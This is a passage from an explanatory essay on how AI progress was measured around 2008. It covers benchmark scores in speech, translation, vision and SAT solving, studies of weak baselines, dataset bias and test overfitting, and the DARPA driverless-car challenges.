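A rising budget can be an equally misleading sign that DARPA liked the results. Spending on the line grew 20%, from $146 million in 2005 to an estimated $175 million in 2008, but it isn't certain that the budget rose every year. For 2008, DARPA's own sheet shows a rise of nearly 6%, while the Computing Research Association reported a fall of 2.7% because it started from a higher figure for 2007.

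More importantly, the growth doesn't support the optimistic case, because it came from work on coordinating decisions, sharing information and keeping military communications running. Spending on that part of the line rose from $41 million to $75 million, more than the increase in the whole line. Over the same three years, spending on the learning assistants fell from $48 million to $34 million.

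## Scores on shared tests in speech, translation, vision and reasoning

DARPA's budget sheets contained no scores for its office assistants, but the agency had insisted on scores in speech recognition since the 1980s. Charles Wayne managed a DARPA speech programme that began in 1986. He got round sponsors' wariness of AI by asking the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to assemble recordings that every team would use, and by judging the programme on the teams' results. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) quotes the language researcher Kenneth Church, who called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Some researchers objected at first to two tests a year, but they were soon testing themselves every hour.

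*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) reports that few papers on language processing had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all did ten years later. By 2008 the field therefore had a fairly long record of scores, which measure results and not just effort.

### How a shared test works

The organisers of a shared test collect examples, such as recorded sentences, and have people write down the correct answer for each one. They split the examples into a training set and a test set. Each team builds a program using the training set and its answers. The teams then get the test examples without the answers, run their programs on them and send in the output. The organisers score every team's output by the same published rule, and they repeat the process the next year. TIMIT, one of the first collections from Wayne's programme, has ten sentences from each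 of 630 American speakers, about five hours of speech.

Test answers have to stay hidden, because a team that has them can adjust its program until it does well on those particular examples. The organisers of PASCAL, a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs, released the test answers in 2007 and saw some evidence that teams were doing this. From 2008 they withheld the answers. In the 2009 translation tests, some teams from a DARPA programme already had access to the test data, so NIST (2009) reported their results separately.

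A test also has to be big enough to detect small gains. With n fresh examples, a program's score is typically within about 1/√n of its true accuracy, which is ten percentage points for 100 examples and one point for 10,000. A one-point gain on a small test may therefore just be luck.

Scores from different years are harder to compare than two teams' scores from the same year. A higher score may only mean that the organisers wrote an easier test that year or, if they reused the old one, that teams had gradually got to know it. The best solution is to keep an old test with hidden answers and run each year's programs on it as well as on the new one. Organisers did this for some of the tests below, but only from 2008 or 2009.

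### Speech

The usual measure in speech recognition is the word error rate. A person writes down exactly what the speaker said (the reference), and the scoring program finds the smallest number of changes that separates the reference from the machine's transcript:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose the speaker says "the committee will meet again on Tuesday to discuss funding" and the machine writes "the committee will meet a gain on Tuesday discuss funding". It has substituted "a" for "again", inserted "gain" and deleted "to". Three errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate of 30%. All errors count the same, so writing "Thursday" for "Tuesday" would raise the rate no more than omitting "to". The rate can exceed 100% if the machine inserts enough extra words.

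Speech recognition on broadcast news improved quickly in the 1990s. In a 1995 pilot test on a business radio programme, the lowest error rate was 27%. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) report in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* that the lowest rate in NIST's main news test fell by a sixth, from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% in 1998, although the recordings were different. Some of the accuracy came from longer computing time, as the best 1998 error rate was 16.1% among programs that had to finish within ten times the length of the recording.

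Telephone conversation is harder, since people interrupt each other, mumble and abandon sentences halfway. Error rates for it level off well above zero in NIST's chart of its test results. A sceptic could fairly cite this as a case of AI getting stuck, but it is evidence about the early 2000s, because the official telephone scores end there. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, the institute last included telephone conversation in October 2004, and its tests in 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009 used only recordings of meetings, where several people talk in one room. The switch also makes speech recognition as a whole look worse than it was, because meetings are a harder task with higher error rates.

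Other evidence suggests that recognition of telephone speech did not improve much after 2004 either. Early in the 2010s the error rate was still around 14%. Microsoft's later paper *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* reports that professional transcribers taking NIST's 2000 telephone test got 5.9% of the words wrong when strangers discussed a set topic, and 11.3% when friends and relatives chatted freely. Machines were therefore making more than twice as many errors as people on the calls between strangers, so the recordings themselves didn't prevent a better score.

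The speech researcher Roger Moore concluded in 2012 that error rates in recognizing conversational speech were levelling off at between 20% and 50%, depending on the material. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) reports this conclusion and an earlier calculation by Moore that helps to explain it. Two studies of broadcast news had found that the error rate fell by a constant amount each time the training data grew by a constant factor. For example, if doubling the data from 100 to 200 hours lowers the error rate by two percentage points, lowering it by another two requires doubling the data again, to 400 hours. Moore extrapolated from these results and estimated that programs would need between 600,000 hours (about 68 years) and 10 million hours of speech to reach zero errors.

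A sceptic would conclude that the programs were not learning language in anything like the way a child does, while an optimist could answer that recordings and computing power kept getting cheaper. Both could be right, but a method that needs twice as much data for each equal improvement will look stuck whenever the supply of data grows more slowly than that.

### Translation

Scoring a translation is more difficult because a sentence has many good translations. From the early 2000s most researchers used BLEU, which measures how many of the machine's word sequences also appear in a human translation. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, the scoring program works out p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, the share of the machine's sequences that match. It then combines them:

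BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B penalizes output that is too short. It is 1 if the machine's text is at least as long as the human translation and less than 1 otherwise. Without B, a program could score well by translating only the few words it was likely to get right.

Take the committee sentence again, this time as the human translation, and suppose the machine produces "the committee will meet on Tuesday to discuss the funding". Nine of its ten words match, because the human translation contains "the" only once and the second "the" earns nothing. Six of the nine two-word sequences match, four of the eight three-word sequences, and two of the seven four-word sequences. The lengths are equal, so B is 1:

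BLEU = (9/10 × 6/9 × 4/8 × 2/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.54

A good alternative such as "on Tuesday the panel will hold another meeting about money" scores zero, since it shares no three-word sequence with the human version. To reduce this problem, NIST compared each output with four independent human translations and calculated the score over the whole test instead of sentence by sentence. BLEU is still useful mainly for comparing programs on the same text, and a score of 0.54 doesn't mean that 54% of the translation is right.

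For this reason, the yearly winning scores from 2002 to 2009 are not directly comparable. In the 2006 round, which covered translation from Arabic and Chinese into English, NIST (2006) warned that changing the type of text or the amount of data used to build a program could greatly affect the program's performance. A winning score might fall from one year to the next simply because the organisers had added a harder kind of writing.

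NIST made a better comparison in its 2009 "Progress" test. It gave teams that had also taken part in 2008 the same older test again and reported results only for those teams (NIST 2009). Grace reads the results as showing that most of them scored higher than the year before. This is good evidence that translation was improving in the late 2000s, at least on this measure, but it covers only one year and leaves out teams that had quit, perhaps because their methods were not improving.

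By about 2009, translation scores were improving in small steps. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, recalled interviewing translation researchers around that time. One had reached a BLEU score of 0.37 when the competition had 0.35. Davis wasn't impressed, but a colleague who specialised in translation told him that two points were really hard to get.

### Vision

In the mid-2000s, vision researchers often used Caltech-101, a collection of photographs to sort into 101 categories. It had no yearly contest with hidden answers. Researchers tested their own programs and published the scores, which are therefore weaker evidence than contest results.

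The PASCAL object recognition contest ran every year from 2005 to 2012. In its later years it used photographs from Flickr and twenty types of object, including buses, cats and potted plants. In the classification task, a program had to decide whether a photograph contained, for example, a bus. In the detection task, it also had to draw a box around each bus, and the box had to overlap the correct one by at least half. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2009) stated that the contest had become the accepted benchmark for object detection.

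The score for each type of object is its average precision. For buses, for example, the program ranks the photographs by how confident it is that they contain a bus. At each photograph that does contain one, the scorer calculates the share of photographs up to that point that contain buses, then averages these shares. If two of five photographs contain buses and the program ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%.

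PASCAL's organisers kept the 2009 test photographs in each later test, so they could score every entry from 2009 to 2012 on the same pictures. They published the results in a retrospective, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues). In classification, the best score was higher in 2012 than in 2009 for all twenty types of object, though some types dipped in between. Detection improved for most types, but less clearly, and Grace notes that progress was slow in 2011 and some scores fell. In a third task, in which programs labelled every pixel, the best accuracy rose steadily each year, even though the number of competing organisations had dropped to three by 2012.

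Despite the overall gains, scores still varied widely with the type and size of object. The best classification entry of 2012 scored about 97% on aeroplanes and 95% on people, but only 61% on bottles and 58% on potted plants. In detection, the organisers compared the top three programs of 2009 with the top three of 2012 on objects of different sizes. All six scored practically zero on the smallest tenth of birds and the smallest tenth of chairs, so the PASCAL record shows no progress on these objects over the three years. A person can usually find a small chair in a photograph, often by working out from the rest of the room where one would be.

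Some of the gains may also have come from more training data. The test pictures stayed the same, but the training set grew from 7,054 photographs in 2009 to 11,540 in 2011. The methods changed gradually. In 2007 the standard approach to classification was to cut an image into small patches, sort the patches into common types and count how often each type occurred. A support vector machine then used these counts to predict whether the object was present. Most winning entries up to 2012 refined this approach or combined it with a detector.

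### Reasoning

Contests for reasoning programs can measure speed because a program can check many logical answers exactly. The Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of statements meets a whole list of conditions. For example, the conditions on three statements A, B and C might be "A or B", "not A, or C" and "not B, or not C". If A is true, the second condition requires C to be true, and the third then requires B to be false. These values meet all three conditions, so the problem has a solution. Three statements have only eight combinations of true and false, but 100 statements have about 10³⁰, and practical problems, such as checking the design of a computer chip, can have many thousands of statements. A good solver avoids trying most of the combinations.

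The international SAT competition runs every solver on a fixed set of problems and records how long each takes. Grace analysed the 2007, 2009 and 2011 contests. She used 189 problems, from industry or written by hand, that appeared in two consecutive contests and had been solved by at least one solver. For each problem she divided the best later time by the best earlier time, then averaged the ratios, so easy and hard problems counted equally.

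Between 2007 and 2009 the average ratio was 0.75, or about 13% less time a year. The organisers used identical computers in both years, so faster hardware can't account for it. Between 2009 and 2011 the ratio was 0.41, or 36% less time a year. By then the organisers had switched to computers with a slightly lower clock speed but much more memory, and Grace doubts that this explains such a large difference. The later figure is less certain because it rests on 51 problems, compared with 138 for the earlier one. Progress was also uneven, with some problems taking hardly any less time than before and a few taking two to ten times longer.

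The solvers improved most on hard problems. Problems that had needed more than 100 seconds became 24% faster to solve each year over the whole period, compared with 9% for those that had needed less than a second. This counts in the optimists' favour, because hard problems limit what people can use a solver for.

Progress in the late 2000s looks less impressive beside earlier gains. João Marques-Silva, a specialist in these programs, compared solvers from different years on nine problems. A 1994 solver failed to solve one of them in the half hour allowed. On the same problem, a 1996 solver took 35 seconds, a 2003 solver about a tenth of a second, and a 2008 solver 0.68 seconds. The 2008 solver was faster than the 2003 one on three harder problems, but only by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5. Two of the nine problems remained unsolved by any solver. Marques-Silva chose the problems to illustrate fast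 progress, and one solver doesn't represent everything available in 2008. Still, the very large gains in this comparison all came by 2003, and the contests from 2007 to 2011 show smaller, fairly steady gains.

### Better algorithms or faster machines

Computers became much faster throughout this period, so programs could improve without new ideas. Grace's study tried to measure how much of the progress came from better algorithms (the step-by-step methods that programs follow). It covered SAT solvers, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and some machine learning. Overall, she estimates that better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as faster hardware.

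The most reliable way to separate the effect of better methods from that of faster hardware is to run old and new programs on the same computer, as the SAT contest did in 2007 and 2009. In a similar comparison of chess programs, a later version of Rybka was about 200 rating points stronger than the best version of 2006 on equal hardware, enough to take roughly three-quarters of the points in a match between them. Where nobody has run such a test, Grace subtracts a rough allowance for hardware from the total improvement, which is much less reliable. For example, the largest number that anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but researchers were also using vastly more computing time on each record. She could not say how much of the growth came from better methods.

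The most quoted evidence for progress in algorithms comes from linear programming, which finds the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when all the costs and limits are simple sums. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that one production-planning problem became about twice as fast to solve every year between 1988 and 2003, a total gain of about 44,000 times. In 2010 a council of scientists who advise the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* cites that statement as an example of the bold claims people make about algorithms.

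Robert Bixby, who worked on commercial solvers, separately estimated that for one type of linear programming, better algorithms gave a 3,300-fold speedup and better machines a 1,600-fold speedup. In principle, the first figure comes from running old and new programs on one machine, and the second from running one program on old and new machines. The combined speedup is about 5.3 million-fold, enough to cut two months of computing to about a second.

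These figures are a poor guide to AI in 2008. Grace thinks it very likely that Grötschel picked the example because the gain was so large. Bixby's factors describe the years before 2004, and his data show little further improvement between 2004 and 2011. Mixed-integer programming, a related field where some quantities must be whole numbers, did continue to advance. Bixby tested versions of the solver CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 practical problems and found that their speed roughly doubled each year. Planning systems use both kinds of program, but few people in the 2008 dispute would have called either kind AI.

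Credit is also hard to split between algorithms and hardware in principle, because the size of the algorithmic gain can depend on the hardware. Suppose an old method takes n² steps to solve a problem of size n, and a new one takes 100n. The new method is ten times faster at n = 1,000 and a thousand times faster at n = 100,000. If only a modern computer can handle the larger problem, most of the new method's apparent advantage depends on having that computer.

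Nobody had run this kind of experiment on a large scale for speech, translation or vision. Results in these fields also depended on training data, which was growing along with the hardware. The scores show that methods, hardware and data together produced better results, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from new ideas.

### What a flat score can mean

The table also includes a series for parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. The parsing figures come from different studies and are only roughly comparable.

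| Series | Years | Change | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast news, lowest word error rate | 1997–1998 | 16.2% to 13.5% | Improved quickly |
| Telephone conversation | to 2004 | Flattened; still about 14% errors in the early 2010s | Stalled |
| Translation, same teams on the same test | 2008–2009 | Most teams scored higher | Improved |
| Parsing, accuracy | 1992–2008 | 90% to 93% | Slowed |
| PASCAL classification, fixed test | 2009–2012 | Higher for all 20 types of object | Improved |
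| PASCAL detection, fixed test | 2009–2012 | Higher for most types; weak in 2011 | Improved, then slowed |
| SAT solvers, time per problem | 2007–2009 | 13% less a year | Improved |
| The same | 2009–2011 | 36% less a year | Improved faster |
| Linear programming, gain from algorithms | up to 2004 | 3,300 times faster | Improved quickly |
| The same | 2004–2011 | Little change | Stalled |

Whether progress has slowed can depend on the units. If a program's error rate falls from 20% to 10% in one period and from 10% to 5% in the next, progress has halved in percentage points but stayed the same in proportion. Grace found that machine learning had "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy", but noted that one more point of accuracy at 90% may matter more to a user than one more point at 30%. That argument applies to parsing but not to telephone speech, where the error rate was barely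 falling in either percentage points or proportion.

A score sometimes levels off because no program could do much better. Some errors are unavoidable when a recording is too poor to make out, or when two careful people would write down different words. The professionals' 11.3% error rate on calls between friends suggests that this limit can be well above zero, but in most of the series here machines were still far from it. PASCAL's organisers found a way to check this without testing people. They used their hidden answers to train a program that combined the seven classification entries of 2012, and the score on potted plants rose from 58% to 71%. The photographs therefore contained information that the best single program was not using.

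A plateau can also mean that a method has stopped producing gains. Davis described how this tends to happen in language and vision. A trivial rule scores surprisingly well at first. For example, a program that takes every pronoun to refer to the most recent possible noun is right 75% or 80% of the time. Some fairly easy improvements follow. Huge amounts of data and a lot of tuning then add a little more, after which each gain takes more work than the last. Davis gave the example of programs that extract facts from news stories. One student's program got about 40% of the facts right in 1979, and 35 years later the best systems got only around 65%, though he warned that the two figures came from different tests. He thought that performance on most such tasks levelled off "considerably below human abilities".

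A contest can prolong this kind of plateau. Everingham and colleagues thought the biggest risk of running PASCAL was that people might drop a promising new method before it matured, because the safest strategy was to improve slightly on the previous year's winner.

The test may also have become too easy to show further progress. At 97% on aeroplanes, a program that halved the gap to a perfect score would gain only about a point and a half. Organisers usually respond by ending the series or moving to something harder, as NIST did when it went from telephone calls to meetings. On a chart, the end of a series can look like stagnation even if the research continues elsewhere.

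In 2008 it was difficult to tell these cases apart from the scores alone. For telephone speech, the gap between machines and people suggests that the existing method had reached its limit, and neural networks did later end that plateau. But nobody could tell from the scores how long it would take to find a better method.

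## Whether the measured gains were real

In a contest such as PASCAL, an outside organiser scores every program. Most claims of progress in the 2000s had no such independent check. Researchers chose an older method to compare with their new one (the baseline), ran both themselves and reported the difference. Between 2006 and 2011, a few researchers in statistics, web search and computer vision examined the reported gains and generally found that the published record made progress look faster than it was.

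### Ten gains over one baseline

The most direct check was on search engines. NIST runs search contests called TREC. Each contest produces a collection of documents, a list of search topics, and people's judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. Researchers then test new methods on these collections for years. The usual score is average precision, which PASCAL also uses, averaged over all the topics.

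*Relative Significance is Insufficient* (2009), by Armstrong, Zobel and two colleagues at the University of Melbourne, reviewed 108 papers that reported scores on TREC collections. The papers came from two leading conferences, one covered from 1998 to 2008 and the other from 2004 to 2008. Scores for the basic task of ranking documents on a new topic showed no upward trend, and many results from 2008 were below the median contest entry of ten years earlier. On one collection, a free search program called Terrier scored 0.248, higher than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. The 108 papers also used 83 different versions of the test collections, which made comparisons hard.

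Yet dozens of these papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones. The Melbourne group's main account of the study, *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), explained that the baselines were generally weak, often below the median of the original contest.

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone making a false claim. Suppose a standard search program scores 0.200, and ten teams each publish a method that raises its score to 0.210, a gain of 5%. If each team had built on the last one's work and kept all of its gain, the tenth program would score 0.200 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 0.326, which is 63% better than the original. But all ten teams started from 0.200, so their best program scores 0.210 and the total improvement is 5%. If somebody else had already reached 0.240, the ten methods haven't improved the best score at all.

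Combining all ten methods in one program only helps if they correct different faults. If every method works by adding related words to the search, the second will add little to the first. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 71 contest entries, using techniques that make search results more varied. A significant gain over a weak baseline was a poor predictor of a gain over a strong one, and some techniques made strong programs worse.

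*Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives a later example. One neural-network method had, according to its inventors, raised the score on a TREC collection by 9%, from 0.255 to 0.279. Yang and colleagues added their own copy of the method to a carefully tuned older program that scored 0.303 by itself, and the score rose by 4%, to 0.315. Four other neural methods brought no significant improvement.

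In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin (2018) suspects that researchers tune their own methods more carefully than the baselines, because a stronger baseline shrinks the win and leading conferences rarely accept a paper without one. Some authors also leave better published results out of their tables. Lin contrasts this with research on language processing, where it is customary to copy the results table from the best previous paper and add a row. His examples of bad practice date from 2018, but researchers were under pressure to report wins before then.

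A weakness of the Melbourne study is that many of the top contest entries had used a long description of each topic, whereas many later papers used only its title, a few words long. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared title-only results with the best title-only contest entries, later papers had beaten the contest more than once on every collection, and on two collections most of them had. The Melbourne group also found steady improvement on one task, picking out the key web pages on a topic. On the TREC collection that Yang and colleagues studied, a paper from 2009 scored 0.369, 11% above the best contest entry of 2004. So the best methods did improve in the late 2000s, though an average paper provided little evidence of it.

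Disagreement among the people judging relevance might also have kept any program from scoring much higher. Kharazmi and colleagues describe one small study that found some support for this idea, but also another in which ideally worded searches nearly doubled the scores.

### Old rules that were nearly as good

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, accepted that newer classifiers often outperformed older ones but thought the gains were too small to matter. Classifiers are programs that sort cases into groups, such as borrowers who will repay a loan and borrowers who won't. One of the oldest is the linear discriminant, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off.

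Hand picked ten data sets at random from a large survey of published comparisons. For each one he took three error rates: m₀ for always guessing the commonest group, m_L for Fisher's rule, and m_T for the best method he could find in the literature. The share of the achievable improvement that Fisher's rule delivers is then

(m₀ − m_L) / (m₀ − m_T)

On a set of medical records known as Pima, guessing was wrong 35.0% of the time, Fisher's rule 22.1% and the best method 19.8%. Fisher's rule therefore achieved 85% of the best method's improvement over guessing (12.9 of 15.2 percentage points), the lowest share among the ten data sets. On two of the data sets, no method had beaten Fisher's rule.

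Hand's explanation is that useful measurements tend to overlap. Suppose every measurement has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other measurement. By his formula, the first measurement explains 25% of the variation in the outcome. The second adds only 8 percentage points, the third 4 and the fourth 2.5, because most of the information in each is already in the earlier ones. Refining a model also tends to produce most of the gain early.

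These small late gains may not survive in practice. Hand had records of 92,258 personal loans from a British bank, and used 2,500 of the earliest customers to build two classifiers, Fisher's rule and a more elaborate decision tree. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer, as the kind of people applying for loans changed. These were two-year loans, so the bank would have had to wait two years to learn which of the early customers had repaid. By then it would have been dealing with roughly the 40,000th customer, and the tree's lead would have begun to fade just as the bank could start using it.

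A colleague pointed out to Hand that his measure can make the old rule look close to the best method even when it makes many more errors. On a data set for labelling parts of images, Fisher's rule achieved 91% of the possible improvement, but its error rate was 8.3%, nearly six times the best method's 1.4%. Whether that difference is small depends on how serious a mistake is. Hand replied that when errors are rare, even a sixfold difference affects few cases.

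The journal printed comments from other statisticians. In *Comment*, Friedman (2006) agreed that researchers oversell new methods but objected that this "does not necessarily imply" a lack of important progress. He gave the reading of handwritten zip codes as an example of such progress. In his *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted the example, noting that the problem probably changes little over time. He agreed that the field had made substantial advances and disputed only how large they were in practical use. Stine, in another *Comment*, had expected such an experienced practitioner to supply more cases of complex methods failing. The bank loans are a good case but only one, and borrowers' behaviour is known to shift.

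### Tests that reward shortcuts

Hand's argument applies only partly to vision, because photographs are much harder to classify than loan applications. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (January 2008), Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo questioned whether the standard vision test, Caltech-101, measured vision at all. They built a deliberately crude program and ran it on the test.

The program was modelled on the first stage of visual processing in the brain. It turns a photograph grey, shrinks it and passes it through 96 filters, each of which responds to edges or stripes of a particular width and angle. A linear classifier then predicts the category from the filters' output. The program has no mechanism for handling changes in an object's position, angle or size, so it should have done badly. Trained on 15 examples of each category, it got 61% right, and with 30 examples it got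 67%, where chance is below 1%. It matched or beat five leading systems, though a newer combination of several methods had scored higher.

Next they made a test that looked far easier. It had only two categories, cars and planes, which they rendered from 3D computer models so that they could control each object's position, size and angle. The program did well when these hardly varied, but as the variation increased, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Training it on fifteen times as many pictures helped only slightly.

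Pinto and colleagues' crude program probably scored high on Caltech-101 because people had composed most of the photographs, placing the object where a photographer would want it, and because the background often went with the category. A program can use such regularities to get the answer right without recognising the object. This is a serious objection to using Caltech-101 scores as evidence of progress, as optimists had done when they cited scores above 40% as a substantial advance. However, Pinto and colleagues reported the car-and-plane test only for their program. The leading systems might have done better on it, since some of them included steps meant to cope with changes of position and size.

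The experiment also shows a limit to Hand's pattern. A linear classifier working directly on the pixels got only 17% of Caltech-101 right after 30 examples. By Hand's formula, that is about a quarter of the improvement the crude program achieved. For photographs, most of the gain came from describing the picture better before classifying it.

Torralba and Efros extended the criticism to other collections in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). They tested whether a program could identify which of twelve well-known collections a photograph came from. It was right 39% of the time. If every collection were a fair sample of the visual world, the program could only have guessed, and would have been right about 8% of the time. Given only cropped images of cars from five collections, a program was still right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech's cars were mostly shown from the side,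 and ImageNet, a very large collection from 2009, had a lot of racing cars.

They then trained a standard program on each of six collections and tested it on all six. The table gives average precision, in per cent, for deciding whether a photograph contains a car.

| Training collection | Test on the same collection | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
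| PASCAL 2007 | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

On average, the score fell by about half when the program was tested on a different collection from the one it was trained on. Someone who looked only at the Caltech-101 result would have thought that recognising cars was a solved problem in 2011. On other collections, the program trained on Caltech-101 did no worse than the one trained on LabelMe, so the misleading figure on this task was its 97% score on Caltech-101 itself. When the program also had to locate the car, Caltech-101 was the worst of the six collections to train on.

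Some of the loss is to be expected. A program trained only on pictures of the backs of racing cars is unlikely to recognise a family saloon as a car, and a test with different photographs may be harder. Torralba and Efros also tested only ordinary, widely available methods, and only on cars and people. Their results for PASCAL are fairly reassuring, because the score for cars dropped by only 7% in relative terms. They also thought that newer collections suggested things were "starting to move in the right direction".

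### Repeated attempts at one test

Hand also worried that hundreds of researchers who reuse one test for years will gradually fit their methods to it. Torralba and Efros shared this worry and called the problem "creeping overfitting".

Hardt and Recht describe how much reusing a test could inflate scores in theory. If 100 programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, roughly half will score slightly above 50% by luck. If only those programs then vote on each question, the vote will get about 57% right, because it combines their small advantages on this test. Starting with 1,000 programs would raise that to about 71%. On a new test the vote would be back at 50%, because the programs are still guessing at random.

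If researchers make k attempts at a test with n examples and use each result to plan the next attempt, the error in the best score can grow in proportion to √(k/n). If they plan every attempt in advance, the error grows only in proportion to √(log k / n). For 1,000 attempts at a test with 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, the first formula gives an error of about 32 percentage points and the second gives less than 3. Real research is much closer to the first case, because researchers read each other's results.

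In 2019 several groups measured the damage and found it much smaller than the theory allows. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Both collections date from the late 2000s. The team drew photographs from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested a decade's worth of programs on the new sets. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower than on the original test set for CIFAR-10, and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

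But the order of the programs hardly changed. The later programs' lead grew on the new tests, with each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponding to about 1.7 points on the new one. The lead should have shrunk if it had come from fitting the old tests. The team also included one pre-deep-learning method for each collection, and these came last on both the old and new tests. The general fall in accuracy seems to have come from slightly harder photographs, because scores almost exactly matched the old ones when the team used the easiest of its new ImageNet candidates.

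Other checks gave similar results. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had served as a benchmark since 1994 with only 10,000 test digits, after the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case* (2019), Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the lost digits, which almost nobody had used for testing. They observed no overfitting, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". Entrants in these competitions can check their scores on one set of examples as they work, but a different set determines the final ranking.

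Hardt and Recht offer two partial explanations. Different programs tend to get the same examples wrong, so a thousand attempts count as far fewer than a thousand independent ones. Researchers also tend to publish only when they clearly beat the previous best result, which limits how much others learn about the test. The pressure to report improvements therefore apparently makes test results somewhat more reliable, even though it does much harm to baselines.

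These results are reassuring about rankings on large tests, but less so about rankings on the small data sets common in the 2000s, because √(k/n) rises as n falls. One of Hand's examples, a set of sonar readings, had 208 cases, and he used half of them for testing. Luck also affects the top of a ranking, and a statistical test found no significant difference among the eight best entries in the 2010 PASCAL contest.

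### How much of this was stagnation

Of these studies, only the one on search compared results on the same tests over many years, so it is the only direct evidence of stagnation. It concerns one task, and Kharazmi and colleagues weakened it considerably. It also covers only published results. Lin thought it plausible that search companies had made large gains by using records of what people click on, which academics don't have. Academic scores could therefore have stayed flat while the search engines people used got better.

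Hand's results support a milder scepticism. They suggest that on ordinary tabular data the big gains came early and later methods added little, which is a reason to doubt claims that each new classifier was a breakthrough. They provide little evidence about speech or images.

The two vision studies show that progress was mismeasured, but they don't show that vision research was standing still, because neither compares earlier programs with later ones. If a crude program can score 67% by using shortcuts, a program that is much better at recognising objects may score about the same, so the test can miss real progress as easily as it can show progress that didn't happen. From 2008, rising Caltech-101 scores were no longer enough on their own to show that the field was progressing.

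Contest results are more reliable evidence of real gains than most published claims. In the SAT competition and the later PASCAL contests, the organisers compared programs directly, so researchers could not choose a weak program to compare with their own.

The criticism is itself some evidence of progress toward sounder foundations. Torralba and Efros remarked that it had become virtually impossible to publish on object recognition at their field's main conference without measured results, which had not been true a few years earlier. But better habits spread slowly. Yang and colleagues examined 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 and found that a third still used a baseline that scored below the median contest entry of 2004.

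## Announced results from 2005 to 2011

Optimists defending AI in 2008 seldom quoted test scores, and instead cited machines that had crossed a desert or beaten professionals at poker. These were mostly public events with referees from outside the winning team, so hardly anyone doubted that they had happened, but people disagreed about what they meant. An optimist would credit a new method that researchers could use on other problems, while a sceptic would credit hard engineering and big computers applied to one narrow task. A rough test of the two explanations is whether later work on other problems used the same methods.

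### Driverless cars

DARPA's Grand Challenge, launched in 2003, required robots to cross the Mojave desert with nobody on board and no human help. For the first race, in March 2004, 107 teams registered and 15 raced, and no robot got further than 5% of the 142-mile course. For the second, in October 2005, 195 teams registered, 23 raced and five finished. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the winner, a Stanford car that covered about 131 miles in just under seven hours, an average of 19 miles an hour.

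Stanley was a diesel Volkswagen with electronic controls and six computers, two of which sat idle during the race. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary pickup truck could physically complete the course, so the problem was mainly software. Lasers on Stanley's roof measured the ground up to 25 metres ahead, which was not far enough for fast driving. The software therefore noted the colours of the ground that the lasers had found to be smooth and looked for those colours further ahead in the camera image. It relearned them continually as the light and the surface changed.

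The rules excluded much of what driving normally involves. Two hours before the start, each team received the route as a list of 2,935 points with speed limits, so the robots did not have to choose a route. When a fast robot caught up with a slow one, officials paused the slow one so that the other could pass it as a stationary obstacle. Thrun and colleagues describe the race as primarily a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at speed.

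DARPA added traffic in the Urban Challenge of November 2007. Eleven robots started a course of about 60 miles around a disused air base in California, sharing the roads with each other and with dozens of cars driven by professionals. They had to obey traffic law, take turns at junctions, merge and park. Six finished, with Carnegie Mellon's car first and Stanford's second. There were no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and the teams again had a map.

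The number of finishers rose from zero to five in 19 months, but some of that improvement must have come from teams having more time to build and test. The contestants' later work is better evidence for the optimists. Google started a driverless-car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanley's team, and hired people from both the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. Dmitri Dolgov and Jesse Levinson both co-wrote *The Stanford Entry in the Urban Challenge* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008). Dolgov later became co-chief executive of Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, and Levinson co-founded its competitor Zoox.

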